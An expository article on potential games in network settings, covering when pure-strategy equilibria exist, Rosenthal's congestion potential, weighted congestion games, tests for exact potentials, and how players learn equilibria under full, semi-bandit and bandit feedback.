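# Potential games on networks: when pure-strategy equilibria exist and whether players can learn them from feedback

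## Games on networks, pure equilibria and potentials

In a game, each player's result depends on what the others do. A potential game is one in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change actions. Many games have no such function. A finite game that has one also has an equilibrium in which every player takes one definite action, and players who improve their own results one at a time eventually reach such an equilibrium. Robert Rosenthal found a large family of these games in 1973, in a model of players who share resources such as roads. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996.

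### Players, actions and equilibrium

A finite game has a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. Such a combination is called an action profile and written a = (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where aᵢ is player i's action and a₋ᵢ the actions of all other players. Traffic models usually use costs, such as minutes of travel, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

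A profile is a pure equilibrium if no player can gain by changing action alone:

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action bᵢ open to that player.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In every profile, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so none of the four profiles is an equilibrium.

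A game with no pure equilibrium can still have an equilibrium if players randomise. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and a mixed equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies from which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing alone. In matching pennies, both players show heads with probability one half. Heads and tails then each yield zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium, counting a pure equilibrium as a mixed one in which each player puts all the probability on one action. His proof defines an adjustment that shifts each player's probability towards any action that would do better than their current mixture. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged, and at that profile no action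 does better.

A mixed equilibrium is hard to maintain because, as Nash's conditions imply, a player who randomises in equilibrium does equally well with every action in the mixture and so has no payoff incentive to keep to the exact probabilities. Many results therefore aim only for an approximate equilibrium. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) defines an ε-equilibrium as a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by unilaterally changing strategy.

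### Two meanings of "network game"

In one sense of the term "game on a network", the players travel through the network. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* describes the standard version, in which each player sends one unit of flow along a single path from an origin to a destination, and the cost of each link depends only on how many players use it. Players compete for links, and any two players may use the same one.

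In the other usage, the players are the nodes of a graph, and their payoffs depend on what their neighbours do. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, place several economic models in this class. If neighbours benefit from each other's spending on a local public good, a player spends less when a neighbour spends more, so the actions are strategic substitutes. If people want to use the same technology as their neighbours, the actions are strategic complements. *Network Games* also uses the phrase in this sense, for players who know only part of the social network.

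Pure equilibria may not exist here either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (Yamamoto, 2015) gives an example with three pairs of radio transmitters and receivers and two channels. Each pair wants to minimise the interference it receives from others on its own channel. Suppose that pair 1 suffers more from pair 3 than from pair 2, pair 2 suffers more from pair 1 than from pair 3, and pair 3 suffers more from pair 2 than from pair 1. If all three share a channel, each wants to leave it. If pairs 1 and 2 share channel 1 while pair 3 has channel 2, pair 2 moves to channel 2 to get away from pair 1. Pair 3 then moves to channel 1 to get away from pair 2, and pair 1 moves to channel 2 to get away from pair 3. After six such moves the pairs are back where they started, and no profile along the way is an equilibrium.

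The example depends on asymmetric interference. If interference between any two pairs were equally strong in both directions, the three assumptions would contradict each other, because the link between 1 and 3 would have to be stronger than the link between 1 and 2, which would have to be stronger than the link between 2 and 3, which would have to be stronger than the link between 1 and 3. Potentials often come from this kind of symmetry.

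### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Let P be a function that gives one number for every action profile. Suppose player i changes from aᵢ to bᵢ while everyone else stays put. P is an exact potential if its change always equals the change in that player's payoff:

uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

It is a weighted potential if each player has a fixed positive weight wᵢ such that

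uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = wᵢ [P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

It is an ordinal potential if only the direction of the change has to agree:

uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > 0 exactly when P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > 0.

An exact potential is a weighted potential with all weights equal to one, and every weighted potential is an ordinal potential. In games with costs, P is usually defined to change with the deviator's cost, so improving moves lower P instead of raising it.

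Monderer and Shapley illustrated the exact case with a prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | Second player defects | Second player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| First player defects | payoffs 1, 1; potential 4 | payoffs 9, 0; potential 3 |
| First player cooperates | payoffs 0, 9; potential 3 | payoffs 6, 6; potential 0 |

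The potential is valid because a player's switch changes that player's payoff and the potential by the same amount. If the second player defects, the first player's switch from cooperation to defection raises the first player's payoff from 0 to 1 and the potential from 3 to 4. If the second player cooperates, the same switch raises the payoff from 6 to 9 and the potential from 0 to 3. The numbers are the same with the players' roles exchanged, and reversing a switch only reverses the signs of both changes.

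Players with such opposed interests can share a potential because each player's payoff also includes a term that the player cannot influence. Subtracting the potential from the first player's payoff leaves −3 in both cells where the second player defects and 6 in both cells where the second player cooperates, so the remainder depends only on the second player's action. Yamamoto states that, in general, a game has an exact potential if and only if each payoff is the sum of a term common to all players and a term that depends only on what the others do. The players' interests conflict only through the second term. For a weighted potential, Yildiz (2024), in the lecture slides *Potential Games*, writes the payoff as wᵢP plus such a term. For instance, doubling the second player's payoffs in the table destroys the exact potential but leaves P as a weighted potential with weights 1 and 2.

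Yildiz also modifies a prisoner's dilemma so that it has only an ordinal potential. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0, and mutual defection gives the first player 1 and the second 2. The number of defectors is an ordinal potential, since defecting always raises a player's own payoff. No exact potential exists, which can be shown by letting the players switch in turn from mutual cooperation until they are back where they started. The first player defects and gains 1, the second defects and gains 2, the first returns to cooperation and loses 1, and the second returns and loses 1. These changes add up to 1, but the changes in an exact potential would add up to 0, because it would return to its starting value. There is no weighted potential either, because the first player's two changes cancel under any weight and the second player's do not.

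A game has an exact potential if and only if the deviating players' gains sum to zero around every closed loop of single-player deviations, and checking loops of four steps is enough. If actions are numbers from an interval and payoffs are smooth, the equivalent condition is ∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ for every two players i and j, so j's action must affect i's marginal payoff exactly as i's action affects j's. An exact potential is unique up to an added constant.

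### Why a potential guarantees a pure equilibrium

Every finite game with an ordinal potential P has a pure equilibrium. There are finitely many profiles, so P has a largest value, at some profile a*. If a player could gain by changing action alone at a*, then by the definition of P that change would raise P above its largest value, which is impossible. So a* is a pure equilibrium. The argument covers exact and weighted potentials too, since both are ordinal. It also shows that any profile from which no single player's change raises P is a pure equilibrium, even if P is larger elsewhere.

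An improvement step is a change of action by one player that makes that player better off, and an improvement path is a sequence of such steps. Each step raises P, so a path can never visit the same profile twice. Since there are finitely many profiles, every path must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium, where no player can improve. Monderer and Shapley named this the finite improvement property. The six-move cycle in the radio pairs' game therefore rules out a potential of any of the three kinds.

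A game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium, but players may fail to find it. The CWI lecture slides *Potential Games* add a third action to matching pennies that gives both players −1 whenever either uses it. If both use it, neither can do better by switching, so the profile is a pure equilibrium. But players who start with heads or tails and switch only to improve their payoffs keep cycling through the original four cells, because switching to the third action never raises a player's payoff.

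The proof bounds the number of steps only by the number of profiles, which already exceeds a billion for thirty players with two actions each. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed that finding a pure equilibrium in congestion games, Rosenthal's model of shared resources, is PLS-complete in general. A fast method for all congestion games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PLS, a broad class of searches for a solution that no small change can improve. They also found a polynomial-time method for the case where all players travel through a network between the same two points.

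The proof also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two neighbours each earn 2 if both adopt standard A, 1 if both adopt B, and nothing if they differ. Their common payoff is an exact potential, with peaks at both matching profiles. From a mismatch, the outcome depends on who moves first, and once both have B, neither gains by switching alone. The finite improvement property covers only moves made one at a time. If both neighbours respond to a mismatch simultaneously, they swap standards and remain mismatched, and they can repeat this for ever.

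A potential can also be highest at an outcome that the players dislike. In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma, the potential is largest at mutual defection, where each player gets 1, and smallest at mutual cooperation, where each gets 6. This can happen because P adds up incentives to deviate and does not, in general, measure welfare.

### What players observe

To make an improvement step, a player must know that another action would give a higher payoff. In repeated play, players have to learn this from feedback, and the theory of learning distinguishes cases by what they see after each round. For example, suppose a driver takes a route made up of two roads and spends 10 minutes on one and 15 on the other.

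- With full feedback, the driver learns how long every available route would have taken that day, given what the other drivers did.
- With semi-bandit feedback, the driver learns the 10 and the 15 separately, and nothing about roads not taken.
- With bandit feedback, the driver learns only the total of 25 minutes.

The word "bandit" comes from the slot machine, which reveals only the payout of the arm just pulled. *The Harder Path* (2026) uses the term in this sense for two-player games in which the players do not know the payoff matrix and observe only their own losses or rewards. The definition varies slightly between papers. In *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) let players see both the cost of each resource they chose and how many others used it.

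A separate restriction is that a learning rule be uncoupled, meaning that a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. It may still depend on their observed actions. In *Learning by Trial and Error*, Young (2008) gives a rule that needs even less information, under which players respond only to the history of their own payoffs. His reason is that a commuter can hardly know the other commuters' strategies or how they affect the journey to work.

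### What it means to learn an equilibrium

In the most demanding sense of learning an equilibrium, play settles. For pure equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell require that, with probability one, the players play the same pure equilibrium in every round from some point on. They give a simple uncoupled rule that achieves this in every finite game with a pure equilibrium. If no player changed action between the last two rounds and a player's own action is a best reply to the others', that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks an action at random. Random search eventually hits the same equilibrium twice in a row, and from then on nobody changes action. They also prove that no uncoupled rule that uses only the last round and stays fixed over time can do the same for all such games. The two-round rule comes with no guarantee of speed. When thirty players with two actions each all pick at random,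 they hit a sole equilibrium in a given round with a probability of less than one in a billion. For mixed equilibria, the corresponding requirement is last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies used in round t themselves approach equilibrium as t grows.

A weaker meaning is that average play approaches equilibrium. Two players who cycle steadily through the four cells of matching pennies each show heads half the time, so their long-run frequencies match the mixed equilibrium. In every round, though, the loser could have won by switching actions. People produced a similar pattern in the experiment that *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* summarises. Fixed pairs repeatedly played games with three actions per player and only one equilibrium, which was mixed. Their average play came close to that equilibrium, but strong cycles persisted.

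Convergence can also be slower for the strategies players actually use than for their average play. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that under bandit feedback the best possible error shrinks like t^(−1/2) for average play but only like t^(−1/3), in expectation, for the strategies in use. Leaving constants aside, reaching an error of 0.01 takes ten thousand rounds for average play and a million for the strategies in use. If players can also see their opponent's actions, an algorithm in the same paper removes this gap, up to factors that depend on the size of the game.

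Finally, players may be at or near an equilibrium most of the time without ever settling. Young's trial-and-error rule has this property in almost all games with a pure equilibrium. Contented players occasionally experiment and keep a new action only if it raises their payoff. Players whose payoffs drop and stay down search at random until they become content again. If each contented player experiments with a small probability p, a single experiment can be enough to move play away from a profile that is not an equilibrium, and this has a probability of order p. Leaving an equilibrium for more than a moment takes at least two experiments close together, which has a probability of order p² or less. By making p small enough, the players can bring the share of rounds spent in pure equilibrium as close to 100% as they like, but they still leave occasionally because they never stop experimenting.

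## Drivers who share roads equally

Rosenthal's 1973 model has a finite number of players and a finite set of resources, which he called primary factors. For example, the players can be drivers and the resources roads. Each driver chooses a route, which is a set of roads, from a list that may differ between drivers. Each driver adds one unit of traffic to every road on their route. If k drivers use road r, each incurs the same cost cᵣ(k), and a driver's total cost is the sum of these costs over the roads on their route.

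### Rosenthal's potential

For each road, the potential adds up the cost that a single user would pay, the cost that each of two users would pay, and so on up to the present number of users:

P(a) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(kᵣ)],

where kᵣ is the number of drivers on road r in profile a. Empty roads contribute nothing.

When one driver changes route and the others keep theirs, roads on both the old and the new route have the same number of users as before, so the driver's cost on them and their part of P stay the same. On each road the driver leaves, the number of users falls from kᵣ to kᵣ − 1, and P loses its last term for that road, cᵣ(kᵣ), which was the driver's cost there. On each road the driver joins, the number rises from kᵣ to kᵣ + 1, and P gains the term cᵣ(kᵣ + 1), which is the driver's cost there now. Summed over all roads, the change in P equals the change in the driver's cost,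 so P is an exact potential.

A road might take each driver 5 minutes if one driver uses it, 7 if two do and 12 if three do. With three drivers, it contributes 5 + 7 + 12 = 24 to the potential P. When one of them leaves, the contribution drops to 5 + 7 = 12, and the decrease of 12 equals the time that driver was spending on the road. The two who remain also save 5 minutes each, but P doesn't include this saving because it changes only by the change in the deviator's own travel time. P therefore differs from total travel time, which was 36 minutes on this road before the driver left.

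Another way to see the result is to imagine the drivers entering the road one at a time and to record for each only the cost at the moment of entry. P is the sum of these entry costs. Because the drivers are interchangeable, the order of entry does not affect the sum, so any driver can be treated as the last to enter. The last driver's entry cost is the cost that everyone on the road actually bears. When vehicles differ in size, the order can matter and the argument may fail.

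Every congestion game is a finite game with a potential, so it has a pure equilibrium. This result is Rosenthal's theorem. Drivers who switch to better routes one at a time will reach such an equilibrium, though it may take a great many steps.

### An example with two equilibria

Rosenthal illustrated his result with a game of two players and six factors, but three roads are enough to reproduce his numbers. A north road and a south road each cost a driver 1 if only one driver uses the road and 4 if both do. The second driver can reach the south road only by a private access road, which costs another 1.

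| | Second driver goes north | Second driver goes south |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes north | costs 4, 4; potential 5 | costs 1, 2; potential 3 |
| First driver goes south | costs 1, 1; potential 2 | costs 4, 5; potential 6 |

If both go north, for example, the north road contributes 1 + 4 = 5. If both go south, the south road contributes 5 and the access road contributes 1.

The two profiles in which the drivers take different roads are both pure equilibria, since a driver who switched would incur a cost of at least 4. Only one of them minimises the potential, at 2. The other, with costs of 1 and 2, has a potential of 3, and any switch by a single driver raises it, so both drivers would have to switch to reach the minimum. If both start on the north road, the equilibrium they reach depends on which driver switches. The potential falls to 2 if the first driver switches and to 3 if the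 second does.

There is also one equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. The first goes north with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/2. On either road, the first driver's average cost is then 2.5 and the second's is 3. Both do worse than in either pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because if the first driver goes north slightly more than two thirds of the time, the second does strictly better by always going south, and the first then does best by always going north.

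### Costs that do not rise with traffic

In Rosenthal's derivation, the costs cᵣ(1), cᵣ(2), cᵣ(3) and so on can be any numbers, including negative ones, which represent benefits. The derivation therefore holds even if a road does not become slower as it fills.

Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads. The cost to each driver on a road is 2 if one driver uses it, 5 if two do and 1 if three do. With all three on the same road, the potential is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. With two on one road and one on the other, it is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. If the lone driver joins the other two, that driver's cost falls from 2 to 1, and the potential also falls by 1. If one of the other two switches roads instead, that driver's cost stays at 5 and the potential does not change. The only pure equilibria are the two profiles in which all three drivers use the same road. Costs that rise and then fall with the number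 of drivers affect which profiles are equilibria, but a pure equilibrium still exists.

What the proof does need is that the cost depends only on the number of users and is the same for each of them.

### How to test a game for an exact potential

The loop condition from the previous section needs only the payoffs, so it can also test games that don't come with a list of roads. Sandholm (2009) recounts in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* that Monderer and Shapley reduced the condition to cycles in which two players switch between two actions each while all other players keep their actions fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second does. If the gains of the players who switch add up to zero around every such cycle, the game has an exact potential.

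Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, proves this by constructing the potential. The proof assigns the value 0 to a starting profile. The value at any other profile is the sum of the deviators' gains along a path that reaches it by changing one player's action at a time. This works only if every path to the same profile gives the same total. A series of swaps can turn one path into another, where each swap reverses the order of two consecutive moves by different players. The two orders together form a four-step cycle, so if the gains around it add up to zero, the swap leaves the total unchanged.

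The construction also shows why an exact potential is unique up to a constant. Its value at the starting profile and the players' gains determine its value at every other profile.

The two-driver game in Rosenthal's example passes the test. Suppose both drivers start on the north road. The first driver moves south, which changes that driver's cost by −3, and the second follows, with a cost change of +4. The first then returns north for a change of −3, and the second returns for a change of +2. The four changes sum to zero. Because there are two players with two actions each, this is the only cycle to check, apart from variations in starting point and direction.

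*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with no potential, in which three players choose between two roads. Driver d₁ wants to avoid driver d₂, and gets −1 if they share a road and 0 otherwise. Driver d₂ wants to be on the same road as d₁, and gets 1 if they share and 0 otherwise. The third player, s, loses 2 for each other player on the same road. If s stays put and d₁ and d₂ start together, d₁ switches roads, d₂ follows, d₁ switches back, and d₂ follows again. Each move gains the driver who makes it 1, so the gains around the cycle add up to 4, while an exact potential would require them to add up to 0. Since every move is an improvement, the cycle also rules out weighted and ordinal potentials. The game has no pure equilibrium, because d₁ and d₂ never both want to stay where they are.

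A game can fail the test and still have a pure equilibrium. If d₂ in the same example must stay on the first road, s still cares where d₁ is but d₁ does not care about s, so the gains around the cycle of s and d₁ add up to 4. But once d₁ moves to the second road, s is indifferent between the two roads and nobody gains by moving. This game has an ordinal potential but no exact one.

### The comparison with conservative forces

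In physics, a force is conservative if it does no net work on an object that moves around a closed path. Gravity, for example, gives no net energy to a climber who returns to the starting point. The work a conservative force does between two points depends only on the points, so each position can be assigned a potential energy. In a game, profiles correspond to positions, and a deviator's gain corresponds to the work done along one step. The gains of d₁ and d₂ are more like the work done by a whirlpool, which pushes an object forward all the way round.

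Candogan and colleagues make the analogy exact by drawing each action profile as a point, connecting profiles that differ in one player's action, and labeling each connection with that player's gain from the change. They split any finite game into a potential part, a harmonic part (in which incentives circulate), and a nonstrategic part (which affects payoffs but not anyone's incentive to change action). A game has an exact potential if and only if its harmonic part is zero. Matching pennies has no potential part.

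In an electrical circuit, the voltages around every loop add up to zero, but there is no need to check every loop, because large loops are sums of small ones. By the same reasoning, *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) finds that a game between two players with m and n actions has only (m − 1)(n − 1) independent four-step cycles. With ten actions each, that leaves 81 equations to check instead of 2,025. If the game is also symmetric, meaning the players have the same actions and the same payoffs when they trade places, n actions leave only (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 equations. For two actions this is zero, so every symmetric two-by-two game, including the prisoner's dilemma, has an exact potential.

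With three actions, one equation remains, and rock-paper-scissors violates it. The equation, in the form given in *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024), requires a player's payoffs from rock against paper, paper against scissors and scissors against rock to have the same sum as the payoffs from the three reversed match-ups. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the first sum is −3 and the second is 3.

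The number of equations to check grows quickly with the number of players. For n players with k actions each, *On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) gives the minimum as (n − 1)kⁿ − nkⁿ⁻¹ + 1, which is about 15 billion for thirty players with two actions each. For games that large, a formula such as Rosenthal's sum, which covers a whole family of games at once, is far more useful than checking individual cycles.

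*The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) shows that the test needs little communication when each of two players knows only their own payoffs. Each player can work out their own gains around every cycle, so the players only have to check whether one list of numbers is the negative of the other. They can do this by comparing short random summaries if they accept a small chance of error. Ordinal potentials, however, are hard to identify even with randomised communication.

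A game that is close to a potential game may still behave much like one. Candogan and colleagues show that if no payoff in one game differs by more than δ from the corresponding payoff in another, then every equilibrium of one is a 2δ-equilibrium of the other, meaning that no player can gain more than 2δ by changing strategy alone. So if actual travel times are always within half a minute of those in a congestion game, then under the profile that minimises Rosenthal's sum, no driver can save more than a minute by changing routes alone.

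It is harder to say whether players can learn such near-equilibria. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) score games by how close they come to having an exact potential. They simulate learning rules with vanishing average regret, meaning that in the long run a player does about as well per round as with the best fixed action. The rules rarely converged in games with scores below 0.4 and mostly converged in those with scores above 0.6. This pattern comes from simulations and does not guarantee the outcome in any particular game. In randomly drawn games, the average score fell as the number of players or actions grew, so large games without special structure should not be expected to score well.

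### Every exact potential game is a congestion game

Rosenthal showed that congestion games have exact potentials. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game, because one can construct resources and costs that reproduce all its payoffs. Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues (1999) gave an easier proof in *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*.

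The idea is to split each payoff into the common potential and a term that the player cannot influence, and to give each part its own resources. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* calls the first part a coordination game and the second a dummy game.

The construction for the coordination game has one resource for every action profile. A player who chooses an action uses every resource whose profile includes that action for that player. At any profile, the only resource that all n players use is the profile's own. That resource gives each player a payoff equal to the potential at that profile, and any resource with fewer than n users gives a payoff of zero.

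To represent the dummy game, we create one resource for each player i and each combination of the other players' actions. Player i always uses this resource. Each other player uses it exactly when their action differs from their action in the combination, so player i is the only user exactly when the others play that combination. Player i then receives the dummy term for that combination. If the resource has two or more users, they receive nothing from it.

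The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section needs eight such resources. Four correspond to the strategy profiles. When two players use one of these, each receives 4 for mutual defection, 3 for either mixed profile and 0 for mutual cooperation. The other four, two for each player, give a sole user −3 if the opponent defects and 6 if the opponent cooperates. A player who defects against a cooperator then receives 3 + 6 = 9, and the cooperator receives 3 − 3 = 0, as in the original game. Some of these resources give more when they are crowded and others give a payoff only to a sole user, so the result would fail if congestion games had to have costs that rise with use.

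The resources in a congestion game can be the links of a network. According to *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*, a finite game can be represented as a network congestion game with equal users and common costs if and only if it has an exact potential.

But the equivalent traffic game is not necessarily easier to work with, because it can need a very large number of resources. Two players with N actions each need N² + 2N resources, a count that also appears in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020). For thirty players with two actions each, the construction above needs 2³⁴ resources, or about 17 billion. A method that is fast relative to the number of resources could therefore still be far too slow for the original game.

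The same paper also points out that the construction sets the payments using the potential, which players who know only their own payoffs may be unable to evaluate. Someone who wants to use the traffic version to find an equilibrium must therefore already know the function they are trying to optimize.

Representing a potential game as a congestion game also gives the players no extra information to learn from. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma sees a payoff of 9 but cannot see that 3 came from one invented resource and 6 from another. Results for drivers with semi-bandit feedback, who see the delay on each road they take, therefore do not automatically carry over to every potential game.

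### A continuum of drivers

Traffic models often replace the finite number of drivers with a continuous flow, in which each driver is too small to affect travel times. Martin Beckmann and colleagues analysed roads in this way in 1956, before Rosenthal. Let xᵣ be the amount of traffic on road r. The sum in Rosenthal's potential becomes an integral:

P(x) = Σᵣ ∫₀^(xᵣ) cᵣ(z) dz.

Moving a small amount of traffic ε from one route to another changes P by about ε times the difference between the two routes' costs. At a minimum of P, therefore, no route in use can cost more than another route open to the same drivers, which is the equilibrium condition for a continuum of drivers. A minimum always exists if the cost functions are continuous, an assumption that is not needed in the finite game.

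For example, suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a north road that takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, and a south road that always takes 20. The potential is 20 − 10x + 10x², which is lowest at x = 1/2, where both roads take 20 minutes. The average travel time would be lowest, at 18.75 minutes, with a quarter of the drivers on the north road, so the equilibrium is again not the best for the drivers as a group.

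If the same traffic is divided among ten drivers, k drivers on the north road take 10 + 2k minutes each. With five drivers on each road, everyone takes 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Having four drivers on the north road is also an equilibrium. They take 18 minutes and the others take 20, but a driver who moved north would raise the time there to 20 and save nothing. In the finite game, travel times can differ between the roads at equilibrium because each driver who switches adds to the time on the road they join. With n drivers split evenly between the roads, Rosenthal's sum divided by n is 17.5 + 5/n, which approaches the continuum value of 17.5 as n grows.

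If costs never fall as traffic increases, the integral is convex, so every equilibrium of the continuum game is a global minimum. Milchtaich proves the corresponding result for payoffs, where the potential is concave and the equilibria maximize it. In the finite game, however, the two drivers in Rosenthal's example can get stuck at an equilibrium with a potential of 3 when the minimum is 2, even though their roads never become faster with traffic.

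When roads get faster as they carry more traffic, a continuum of drivers can have equilibria that are not even local minima of the potential. Suppose each of two roads takes 3 − 2x minutes when it carries a share x of the traffic. An even split is an equilibrium, because both roads take 2 minutes and no infinitely small driver can change that. But the potential is at its highest there, and if slightly more than half the drivers are on one road, that road becomes faster and attracts the rest. With only two drivers, an even split is not an equilibrium. A road takes 2 minutes for one of them and 1 minute for both together, so either driver gains by joining the other.

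## Vehicles of different sizes on the same roads

A truck slows traffic more than a car does. A weighted congestion game models this by giving each player i a positive load wᵢ, which the player adds to every road on their route. The travel time on road r is cᵣ(x), where x is the total load on the road rather than the number of drivers. All drivers on the same road still have the same travel time.

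Some papers define a player's cost as travel time, and others as travel time multiplied by the player's load. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, point out that both definitions give the same equilibria, because multiplying all of a player's costs by a fixed positive number does not change which switches are improvements. The choice affects only whether a potential counts as exact or weighted.

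### Why the order of entry matters

Rosenthal's potential adds up the travel times that drivers face as they enter a road one by one. Suppose a car with load 1 and a truck with load 2 use a road that takes x² minutes when the total load is x. If the car enters first, the travel times are 1 and 9 minutes, which add up to 10. If the truck enters first, they are 4 and 9, which add up to 13. For the sum to be a potential, it must be the same in either order, because either driver may be the next to leave.

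Multiplying each entry time by the entrant's load does not help on this road. The totals become 1·1 + 2·9 = 19 and 2·4 + 1·9 = 17. But on a road that takes x minutes, they are 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 and 2·2 + 1·3 = 7. In general, two vehicles with loads w and v can join a road with load r in either order if

w c(r + w) + v c(r + w + v) = v c(r + v) + w c(r + w + v).

Harks and colleagues derived this equation from the four-step cycle test. They proved that, among functions bounded on every closed interval of positive loads, only affine functions ax + b satisfy it for all loads. If cost means travel time multiplied by load, affine functions are therefore the only ones that guarantee an exact potential in every weighted congestion game.

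A particular set of loads may allow more travel-time functions. With three vehicles of loads 1, 2 and 5, the possible loads on a road in use are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Harks and colleagues give a function that takes the values 0, 5, 10, 8, 10, 10 and 10 at these loads and satisfies the equation in every case. If all roads have this travel time, the three drivers' game has an exact potential whatever their routes, although the function is far from affine.

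### A network without a pure equilibrium

According to Milchtaich's *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (2015), Libman and Orda gave the first example in 2001 of a weighted network game without a pure equilibrium. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) gives another, with one vehicle of load 1, here called the car, and one of load 2, the truck. Both go from a start to an end, either by a direct road or through a north junction, a south junction or both. A one-way road leads from the north junction to the south junction.

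| Road | Minutes at load x | Car alone | Truck alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 47x | 47 | 94 | 141 |
| Start to north | 3x² | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| North to end | x² + 44 | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| Start to south | x + 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| South to end | 13x | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| North to south | 6x² | 6 | 24 | 54 |

Suppose the car takes the crossing route, from the start to the north junction, then the south junction, then the end, while the truck passes through only the north junction.

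1. The truck driver takes 27 + 48 = 75 minutes and switches to the southern route, which takes 35 + 39 = 74.
2. The car driver now shares the last road with the truck and takes 3 + 6 + 39 = 48 minutes. The direct road takes 47, so the car driver switches to it.
3. With the car gone, the truck driver's southern route takes 35 + 26 = 61 minutes and the northern one 12 + 48 = 60, so the truck goes back north.
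4. The car driver can now reduce 47 minutes to 27 + 6 + 13 = 46 by returning to the crossing route, which restores the original profile.

None of the other profiles is an equilibrium either. The car driver's best reply is the crossing route if the truck is on the northern or direct route, and the direct road otherwise. The truck driver's best reply is the southern route if the car is on the crossing route, and the northern one if the car is on the direct road. Goemans and colleagues call a set of profiles a "sink equilibrium" if players who make best replies can get from any profile in the set to any other but can never leave the set. The four profiles in this cycle form the game's only sink equilibrium.

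Closing the direct road would create a pure equilibrium. The car would take the crossing route in 48 minutes and the truck the southern one in 74, and neither driver could do better on the remaining roads. Milchtaich's results imply that this network of five roads always has a pure equilibrium if all vehicles may use all roads and no road gets faster as its load increases. He also identifies all of the few other networks between two points that have this property. Nearly all consist of parallel roads, small variations on three parallel roads, or such networks joined end to end.

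### A potential for affine costs

If every road takes aᵣx + bᵣ minutes, the load-weighted sum of entry times does not depend on the order of entry. Written without reference to any order, it is

P = Σᵣ [aᵣ(xᵣ² + Σwᵢ²)/2 + bᵣxᵣ],

where xᵣ is the total load on road r and the inner sum covers the vehicles on it. Suppose a vehicle with load w joins a road that already carries load x. The road's contribution to P rises by

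a[(x + w)² − x² + w²]/2 + bw = aw(x + w) + bw = w[a(x + w) + b],

which is the vehicle's load times its driver's travel time on that road. When the vehicle leaves, the contribution falls by the same amount. If a driver changes route, P therefore changes by the driver's load times the change in their travel time. P is an exact potential if players' costs include the factor w, and a weighted potential with weights 1/wᵢ if their costs are travel times.

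Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis proved in *Selfish unsplittable flows* (2005) that network games with linear delays have a potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium, even if the drivers' loads differ. As in Rosenthal's model, drivers who switch to faster routes one at a time reach an equilibrium, and they can do so without knowing anyone's load.

### A potential for exponential costs

Now suppose road r takes aᵣe^(φxᵣ) + bᵣ minutes. The constants aᵣ and bᵣ may differ between roads, but the exponent φ is positive and the same for all of them. Consider

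P = Σᵣ [aᵣe^(φxᵣ) + bᵣΣ(1 − e^(−φwᵢ))].

When a vehicle with load w joins a road and brings its load to x, the first term rises by

ae^(φx) − ae^(φ(x−w)) = (1 − e^(−φw)) ae^(φx),

and the second by (1 − e^(−φw))b. Together they rise by 1 − e^(−φw) times the driver's travel time. The factor is positive and depends only on the vehicle, so P is a weighted potential. If φ differed between roads, so would the factor, and the argument would fail. A negative φ makes the factor negative, in which case −P is the potential.

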